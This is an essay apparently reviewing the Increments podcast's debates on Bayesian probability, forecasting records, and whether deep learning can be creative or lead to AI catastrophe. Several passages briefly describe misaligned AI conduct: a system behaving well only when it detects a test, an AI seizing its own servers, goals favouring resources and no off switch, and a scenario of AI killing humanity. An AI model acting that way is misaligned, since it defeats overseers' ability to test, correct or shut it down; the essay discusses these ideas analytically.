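Bayesians often answer that a person whose beliefs break the rules of probability will lose money. Masrani sets out this "Dutch book" argument in his essay *The Credence Assumption* (2021). Someone who gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.9 to its denial should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true, and the same for one that returns a dollar if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $1.80 and gets back only $1.

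Masrani traces such arguments to Cox's theorem, which states that any measure of belief meeting three conditions must behave like probability. The first condition is that a single real number represents each belief. Masrani declines to assume this, and says that the supposed laws of rationality then disappear, whereas a law of physics would not. He is mistaken about the history, because the arguments are separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* distinguishes accuracy arguments from both betting arguments and Cox's. But in their usual forms, all three assume that beliefs already have numbers, so his objection applies to all three.

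Another of his essays, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, describes his alternative. A decision-maker thinks of possible actions, lets other people criticise them, repeats this in proportion to how important the decision is, and chooses the option that best survives the criticism. This describes most good decisions better than a formula does, and unlike a calculation over a fixed list, it leaves room for inventing a new option. It helps less when the options are fixed and only the price is in question.

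Shapira's example was the American presidential election, then days away. He asked whether the hosts would stake $10 against his $1,000 on either candidate, and Chugg said yes. That bet makes money on average only if the chance of winning is above 10/1,010, or about 1 percent, so being willing to take either side implies giving each candidate a chance of between 1 and 99 percent. Chugg agreed that he would eventually refuse if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000. He denied that the resulting figure was the same sort of thing as a statistician's expected value, but later said that betting was the biggest challenge to Popper's view. His choices show a range of odds, which is less specific than a credence.

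### Scott Alexander's five arguments

The hosts had already argued about this with Scott Alexander. His 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defended giving probabilities to one-off events, such as a landing on Mars. The hosts replied in June of that year in episode 69, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They said they were not defending frequentism, the view that probability is how often something happens in repeated trials.

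Alexander's first argument is that percentages are convenient. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy are both "very unlikely", but the first is far easier to imagine. Percentages can express a hundred degrees of likelihood instead of the four or five that words can, and he says that forbidding percentages is "crippling" people's ability to communicate. The hosts replied that his interpretation of probability is what cripples communication, because it hides which numbers rest on data.

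The sharpest disagreement was over Alexander's second argument. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes he has sorted into two groups and labelled heads and tails without revealing which is which. He answers 50 percent each time, arguing that a probability describes the relative likelihood of the outcomes, not how much is known about them. People can ask about that separately. The hosts called it insane for one number to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea".

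Alexander is right about a single bet at even odds, but the two coins differ once someone flips twice. Two heads in a row have a probability of 1/4 with the fair coin. With the coin of unknown bias, they have a probability of 1/3 if every degree of bias is equally likely, since a first head suggests that the coin favours heads. After ten straight heads, the probability of another is 1/2 with the fair coin and 11/12 with the other. Bayesians can represent this difference, but they need a spread of probabilities over the possible biases, which a single figure of 50 percent omits. The hosts are right that a published P(doom) leaves this information out. But Masrani also uses 50 percent to express ignorance. He told Shapira that predictions more than a year or two ahead would all end up "50 50" because nobody has any idea.

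Alexander next asks what professional forecasters are good at, if not finding probabilities. When Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, gives a 17 percent chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, an oil trader does better by using that number than by using 38 percent. Anyone with a metaphysical objection can call the number a "shmrobability" and still use it the same way. The hosts questioned how good such forecasters are, and distinguished marginal from conditional guarantees. A team's 17 percent forecasts may come true 17 percent of the time over all its questions, but the rate could be 5 percent for impeachments and 30 percent for wars. This is a sound warning about relying on a team's general record for an unusual question, but it doesn't make the 17 percent meaningless.

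Alexander rejects the charge that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning, replying that a probability is what reasoning produces. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming, since both point to arguments that one can read. The hosts quoted Michael Story, who has written about superforecasting, on the British government's response to COVID. Story said that the adviser Dominic Cummings found explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts. Chugg told Shapira something similar. If one analyst gives nuclear war a 1 in 10 chance and another gives it 1 in 50, they will have to argue about alliances and incentives, and he sees no use in a new number at the end. But a minister deciding how many hospital beds to prepare would probably want a number as well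 as the explanation.

Alexander ends by considering the objection that AI is harder to model than rockets or politics. He agrees that people should hold such estimates lightly, but says that someone with truly no knowledge should give 50 percent, and that anyone who finds this absurd must know something. His coin example doesn't support the 50 percent, because there he made the two sides symmetrical by assigning the labels arbitrarily and hiding them. "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not" have no such symmetry. If we divide the second outcome into "AI does little" and "AI does much good", equal ignorance of all three suggests a one-third chance that AI destroys the world. The hosts' demand that forecasters state their assumptions is strongest here, since the choice of categories is an assumption that determines the answer.

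### Meadows and Anyos push back

Richard Meadows, a finance journalist, defended Alexander in episode 70, *and Bayes Bites Back*. He asked whether Bayesian reasoning might be optimal in theory, with everyone else just coping with uncertainty, and whether it makes people more open-minded. One test case was Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. The hosts answered that someone has to decide what counts as a piece of evidence and what it bears on, because the world doesn't come divided into pieces labelled as evidence.

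Their recent example was Rootclaim, a company that applies Bayesian calculation to public controversies and had just lost a $100,000 debate over whether COVID came from a laboratory. Rootclaim's calculation strongly favoured the laboratory, while its opponent's calculation used much of the same evidence and strongly favoured a natural origin. Bayes' theorem could not settle which inputs to use. Meadows could fairly reply that writing the inputs down showed everyone where the two sides differed.

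In the earlier episode 46, the podcaster Nick Anyos, who also took the Bayesian side, pressed the hosts on whether quantifying beliefs helps even if the numbers are rough. They distinguished prediction from explanation, and Bayesian statistics from Bayesian epistemology. They also cited a forecast they admire, made by the scientist Vaclav Smil in 2008. Smil calculated that the average gap between past influenza pandemics was 28 years and the longest was 53. He added each to 1968, the date of the last one, to get a danger period of 1996 to 2021. COVID arrived in that period, although it was not influenza. Smil had to assume that the future would resemble a handful of past gaps, so even the kind of number the hosts prefer depends on judgement.

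### What the forecasting records show

Shapira's best evidence was the record of prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. He said that events given a 70 percent chance on the site Manifold had happened about 68 percent of the time, a record forecasters call well calibrated. Chugg mentioned that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had given the invasion only a 15 percent chance. Shapira replied that events given a 15 percent chance should happen about 15 percent of the time, so one miss proves little.

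Masrani answered that it is easy to be well calibrated on easy questions, since he can safely predict that planes will fly next Christmas. He also cited an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum which, as he recalled, found good calibration only over short horizons, perhaps as short as a year, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock's warning against forecasting more than ten years ahead. Shapira took this as conceding almost everything. The concession is important, because if numbers for one-off political events can be reliable a year ahead, they are not meaningless merely because no dataset produced them. But Shapira's P(doom) covers decades, so he needed forecasts to be reliable over longer periods.

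Chugg was more doubtful about individual forecasters. He used the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and averages over all questions. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and Chugg put superforecasters at about 0.2, which he equated with 60 to 65 percent accuracy. A well-calibrated forecaster who scores 0.2 could be right anywhere from 60 to 72 percent of the time. Tetlock's *Superforecasting* uses a scale twice as large, on which 0.2 would mean at least 80 percent accuracy. Chugg also cited a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, a Samotsvety forecaster, which cut superforecasters' supposed 30 percent advantage over experts to about 10 percent and found even that statistically insignificant. This is a reason not to rank superforecasters above experts, but it isn't evidence that either group fails to beat chance.

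Chugg then said that if superforecasters' accuracy kept rising towards 80 or 85 percent, it would come close to refuting him. Shapira objected that nobody could pass this test on chaotic questions, however good their method. AI has since made the test practical. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the combined forecast of users of the site Metaculus, but were still well behind its professional forecasters. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he expects to learn within a year or two whether AI models level off near the best humans or go far beyond them. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that they will level off, because most forecasting questions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, from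 the forecasting company Good Judgment, adds that no AI has yet faced the company's superforecasters on the same questions under the same rules.

### The 2022 tournament

Masrani also asked what market prices implied about the chance of doom. Shapira said they couldn't be used to estimate it, since nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world. He offered a private bet instead: the hosts would give him $1,000 now, and in 20 years he would return double, plus interest. Masrani suspected that Shapira trusted markets only when they supported his views, but Shapira was right about the problem with payment.

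The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Chugg has written about on his blog, tried to get around the difficulty of scoring long-range forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together superforecasters and experts on particular risks. For questions that nobody could score in time, it rewarded participants partly for predicting one another's forecasts, and it encouraged them to argue. Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that the 169 participants hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3 percent.

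The two groups were therefore still far from agreeing on a number after months of argument and shared evidence. That supports the hosts' view that such estimates mostly reflect what people already believed, though it doesn't show that both groups were wrong.

Forecasters in the tournament also made predictions about the near future, and by 2025 the institute could score some of them. Four questions concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

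The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more badly than the experts did, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, so this doesn't make the experts right about extinction. It does weaken evidence the hosts have used. In the references for episode 76, Chugg and Masrani listed a superforecaster P(doom) of about 1 percent, which was the median for extinction from all causes. It was fair to confront Shapira with this figure, because he trusts the method that produced it. But the hosts think such figures are meaningless, so they can't take much comfort from a low one.

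## Why do the hosts doubt that AI will end humanity, and how have their arguments fared?

Chugg and Masrani doubt AI doom because of how machines learn, and their reasons don't depend on anyone's forecast. They do think AI can cause harm. In the first debate with Shapira, Masrani called autonomous weapons and face recognition huge problems that people will have to work on. But he called the fear of superintelligence science fiction, including Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them, people included. He admitted that he hadn't read all of Yudkowsky, and asked Shapira to take him through the argument step by step in case he had missed something.

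The argument that AI will end humanity needs two claims. The first is that people will build AI that outthinks them at nearly everything. The second is that such an AI would probably destroy them, because nobody knows how to give it goals compatible with human survival, and because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch. The hosts argue mostly against the first claim. But how capable an AI is doesn't settle whether it is dangerous, since a machine that discovers new physics could stay obedient and one with no original ideas could still guide a swarm of armed drones.

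### Thermometers, monkeys and Go

In July 2022 the hosts read a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations* in which Popper asks what separates a talking machine from a person. He distinguished four uses of language: expressing a state, signalling, describing and arguing. A thermometer expresses its state and signals it to us, but "We do not argue with a thermometer," Popper wrote in a line Increments quotes. He thought once we understand how a machine works, we won't seriously argue with it either, unless we believe it is relaying a person's arguments, as a radio does.

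Deutsch expects more of machines than Popper did. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, so some program must be able to think. He says nobody knows how to write that program because nobody yet understands creativity. The hosts' later arguments fit this view better than Popper's, since they target deep learning, the method behind today's AI, rather than computers in general. Deutsch also holds that an AGI would be a person, a question the hosts discussed in episode 43 (2022).

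In episode 45, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed four fallacies from her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The most important for the hosts is the belief that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes an old joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The other three fallacies are assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, taking words like "understand" literally when they are used to describe programs, and thinking that intelligence happens only in the brain. The joke fits language models less well than it fit the chess programs and image classifiers of the time. Engineers train a language model only to predict the next word, but the same model then translates, writes software and answers medical questions.

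Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and was more worried than the hosts, joined them in 2023 for episode 49. They asked her whether AI safety is just quality assurance. If it is, a model that misbehaves is a faulty product, and engineers can find and fix the fault as they do with cars. The case for concern is that this process works only if people can detect the faults and survive them. Engineers could not recall an AI that had already taken control of its own servers the way a carmaker recalls a car after the first crashes, and testing is less informative if a system behaves well only when it detects a test.

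In January 2024 Bruce Nielson and the hosts discussed whether proving theorems counts as creativity and whether AlphaGo was creative. The question about theorems dates from the start of AI research, when in 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that commentators first took for a mistake. The program had estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. Anyone who denies that the move was creative has to say what it lacked, and the answer closest to Deutsch's view is that AlphaGo could not explain it.

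### The argument about creativity

In November 2024 the hosts returned to Shapira's show for more than two hours on AI itself. The topics that Increments lists include definitions of "new knowledge", the reliance of deep learning on induction, the limits of statistical prediction and whether AIs can be creative. With Deutsch's account of creativity filling the gaps between these topics, the argument runs roughly as follows:

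1. Deep learning finds patterns in data and extends them to new cases.
2. New explanations do not come from data. People guess them, and then criticise their guesses.
3. A creative mind is one that can produce new explanations.
4. So more data and bigger networks will not turn deep learning into a creative mind.

A deep-learning system is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program gives it an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts every number slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In 1910, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicted. A network trained on enough observations could have learned to predict Mercury's position, including the discrepancy, but nothing in its training would have led it to the idea that mass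 curves space and time, which Einstein reached while working on a different problem.

This is a good example of the difference between prediction and explanation, but it's less clear that it describes a limit of deep learning. The hosts deny that anybody learns by induction, so it is awkward for them to say that deep learning relies on it. Training starts with random numbers and improves them by trial and error, which sounds like Popper's account of learning. The hosts could reply that the engineers do the guessing when they choose the network's design and decide what counts as an error, and that training only sets the numbers within that design. But a network with hundreds of billions of these numbers could contain procedures that no engineer thought of.

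There is evidence that neural networks rely on similarity to data they have already seen. Ben Recht, the hosts' guest in episode 91, tested this with colleagues in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new set of test photographs, following the procedure used for a standard set as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. But the classifiers that did best on the old set also did best on the new one, so years of progress had not come from memorisation alone.

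To answer the claim that explanations do not come from data, Shapira starts with Solomonoff induction, the idealised procedure he defended in the first debate. Every computable theory is already among its candidates, so nobody needs to extract general relativity from a table of observations. The hosts could make a strong reply: a library of every possible book would contain every discovery, but a reader would learn nothing from it without a way to find the right book. Finding good candidates among endless bad ones is the hard part of creativity, and Solomonoff induction avoids it only by checking everything.

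Real machines have other ways to search. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero (2017) without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, adjusting towards the moves that won, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AI companies now train language models in a similar way. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A system trained like this makes guesses and has its errors eliminated, so it is no longer limited to extending patterns in what people have written. People still supply the standard of success, however, which is easy to write down for Go but hard for a good theory of consciousness.

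The hosts and Shapira also discussed predictions of what deep learning cannot accomplish, and whether ChatGPT can write funny jokes. Jokes are a fair test because a good one has to be new, and changing a word or two usually ruins it. In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90 percent of the results were the same 25 jokes. But in *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz gave ChatGPT and ordinary people the same comic tasks, such as completing a sentence or writing an insult. Raters who did not know the source found ChatGPT's attempts funnier than those of 63 to 87 percent of the people, depending on the task. Professional comedians who tried such models in another 2024 study were unimpressed, and one compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s". So by the time of the debate, ChatGPT was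 already funnier than most people but less funny than professional comedians. This fits poorly with a principle about what machines can never do, because most people are creative minds on Deutsch's view, and ChatGPT was funnier than most of them.

### Trends and synthetic data

The debate with Shapira also covered trends versus principles, a subject the hosts returned to in August 2025 in the episode *Disbelieving AI 2027*. In it they respond to a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. The video dramatises "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By the end of 2027 its model Agent-5 is superintelligent. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

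Chugg and Masrani object to arguments from authority, question the incentives of superforecasters and warn against reasoning from trends. Popper had made the last point about history, arguing that a trend continues only as long as the conditions that sustain it, so anyone who extends it has to explain those conditions. In 2025 the research group METR found that the length of the software tasks AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The curve doesn't show what sustains this trend, so it can't establish whether the trend will continue or stop. A sceptic who predicts that it will stop has to name a condition that is about to fail.

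The hosts argued that AI companies may run out of high-quality text, and cited an estimate that this would happen in about 2027 or 2028. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Companies could then train models on text generated by other models, known as synthetic data, but the hosts' show notes cite a *Nature* paper as showing that synthetic data can't be used to train bigger models.

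*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, fits that description. The researchers took a small language model with 125 million parameters, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, and had it generate text. They trained a second copy on that text, a third on the second's output, and so on. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and errors accumulated. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. However, when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse. All the models were the same size, so the experiment did not test whether synthetic data can be used to train bigger ones.

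Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at this more closely in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Shumailov's team had mostly thrown away each generation's data before training the next, whereas the internet keeps its old text when new text arrives. For a simple statistical model, a straight-line fit to noisy data, Gerstgrasser's team could calculate the difference. If each generation's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, and after n rounds the error is n times its original size. If the data pile up instead, each new round matters less, and the total stays below

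1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many rounds follow. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

Companies also choose which synthetic data to use, which neither of these experiments tried to imitate. Eight months before the hosts' episode, Microsoft released Phi-4 (2024), a model trained largely on synthetic text, much of it from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Synthetic data can fail, and the show notes also point to a warning by the statistician Michael I. Jordan about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists who treat its predictions as measurements can end up confident and wrong. But the remedy Jordan and his colleagues propose in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023) is to keep using the predictions and correct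 them with a small number of real measurements. The hosts' claim that synthetic data does not work was already too strong when they made it.

### What AI systems did in 2026

If deep learning could not create new knowledge, it should have failed at famous old problems whose answers are not in its training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance*, Shapira explained the result to his viewers and discussed whether these are "the last days of human relevance". Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, meaning that the number of pairs stays below any fixed power of n above 1, such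 as n¹·⁰¹, once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit.

AI has also produced mathematical results that go beyond finding counterexamples, which could be dismissed as the kind of search computers have always been good at. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the 1970s about a quantity called the permanent. Mathematicians calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers in the same way as its determinant, except that they add all the terms instead of subtracting half of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that the proofs establish that this small change makes the permanent impossible to compute with any polynomial number of additions and multiplications. No search through examples could establish this, because the result rules out every possible method of this kind. In December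 the LessWrong writer djbinder, in "Quantifying the mathocalypse", counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the previous decade.

These proofs are new knowledge in any ordinary sense of the words. The hosts might use a narrower definition, and they did argue about the definition with Shapira. In a 2021 episode, they also discussed mathematical explanation with the philosopher Mark Colyvan, including how some proofs show why a theorem is true while others show only that it is. They could therefore say that an AI proof settles a question without explaining anything. But they would have to argue this for each proof, and a mathematician who learns a new technique from a machine's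 proof has surely been given an explanation.

A better reply, reconstructed here because the hosts are not on record as making it, starts from Popper's three steps of problem, tentative theory and error elimination. Erdős posed the problem, and errors are unusually easy to eliminate in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The machines have therefore shown only that they can produce the tentative theory. Physics and politics have no checker that works in seconds, and nobody has listed the most important problems in either. With this reply, the hosts would have to give up the claim that deep learning cannot guess anything new, but they could still doubt that it can do so where criticism is slow. They would be refuted if an AI found and explained a new physical law in a field where nobody had told it what to look for.

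The hosts could also say that the systems of 2026 are no longer pure deep learning, because they add search and automatic checking. That is partly right, but the systems still consist mainly of large neural networks. If "deep learning" comes to mean whichever methods have not yet succeeded, no result could refute the prediction, which is the fault Popper found in Adler's psychology.

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters the hosts had criticised, said in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Until then, even the project's forecaster with the earliest predictions had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The hosts' objection to trends still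 applies, because a speed-up today doesn't guarantee another next year. The scenario they disbelieved has not come true, but it looks less far-fetched than it did when they recorded the episode.

### Would a capable AI be dangerous?

None of these proofs shows that AI will kill anyone. A system can settle a question in geometry and have no goals outside the task, so Shapira needs a separate argument that AI's ability will lead to catastrophe. Because the hosts have emphasized creativity, they have developed their answer to that argument less, but Deutsch's philosophy contains one.

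If people are universal explainers, no mind can understand anything that people in principle cannot. A superintelligence would be faster and have more memory, but people could use computers to narrow both gaps. It would also be a person, able to criticise its own goals, so it would not turn the world into paperclips just because somebody told it to. Deutsch concludes that we should reason with such minds, as we do with children, and that trying to control them permanently would be wrong and dangerous.

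The weak point in this argument is that equal understanding does not protect people from defeat. The Aztecs were universal explainers as much as the Spanish were, but the Spanish still conquered them with the help of steel, horses, smallpox and local allies. A million copies of a mind no deeper than ours, each working a hundred times faster, might likewise defeat us without being incomprehensible to us. An AI's ability to revise a goal of making paperclips also doesn't determine what goal it would choose instead. People can criticise their own aims too, and some have become worse after thinking hard about them.

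If the hosts are right that AI will never become a person in Deutsch's sense, it will also lack the capacity for moral criticism that makes Deutsch hopeful, yet it could still write software, design molecules and carry out long plans. Masrani worries about autonomous weapons, so he already accepts that a machine can kill without having an original thought.

The hosts would naturally answer that such a machine is a tool, and that the danger comes from whoever uses it. In April 2026, before the journalist Robert Wright published his book *The God Test*, they argued with him about whether AI is best viewed as a tool or as superintelligence, and discussed whether language models have decoded the meaning in language (Wright, 2026, *AI, Evolution, and The God Test*). Calling AI a tool works well for a program that answers a question and stops, but less well for an agent left running for days with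 access to the internet and a bank account, because the user doesn't decide on each action the way someone using a hammer decides on each blow.
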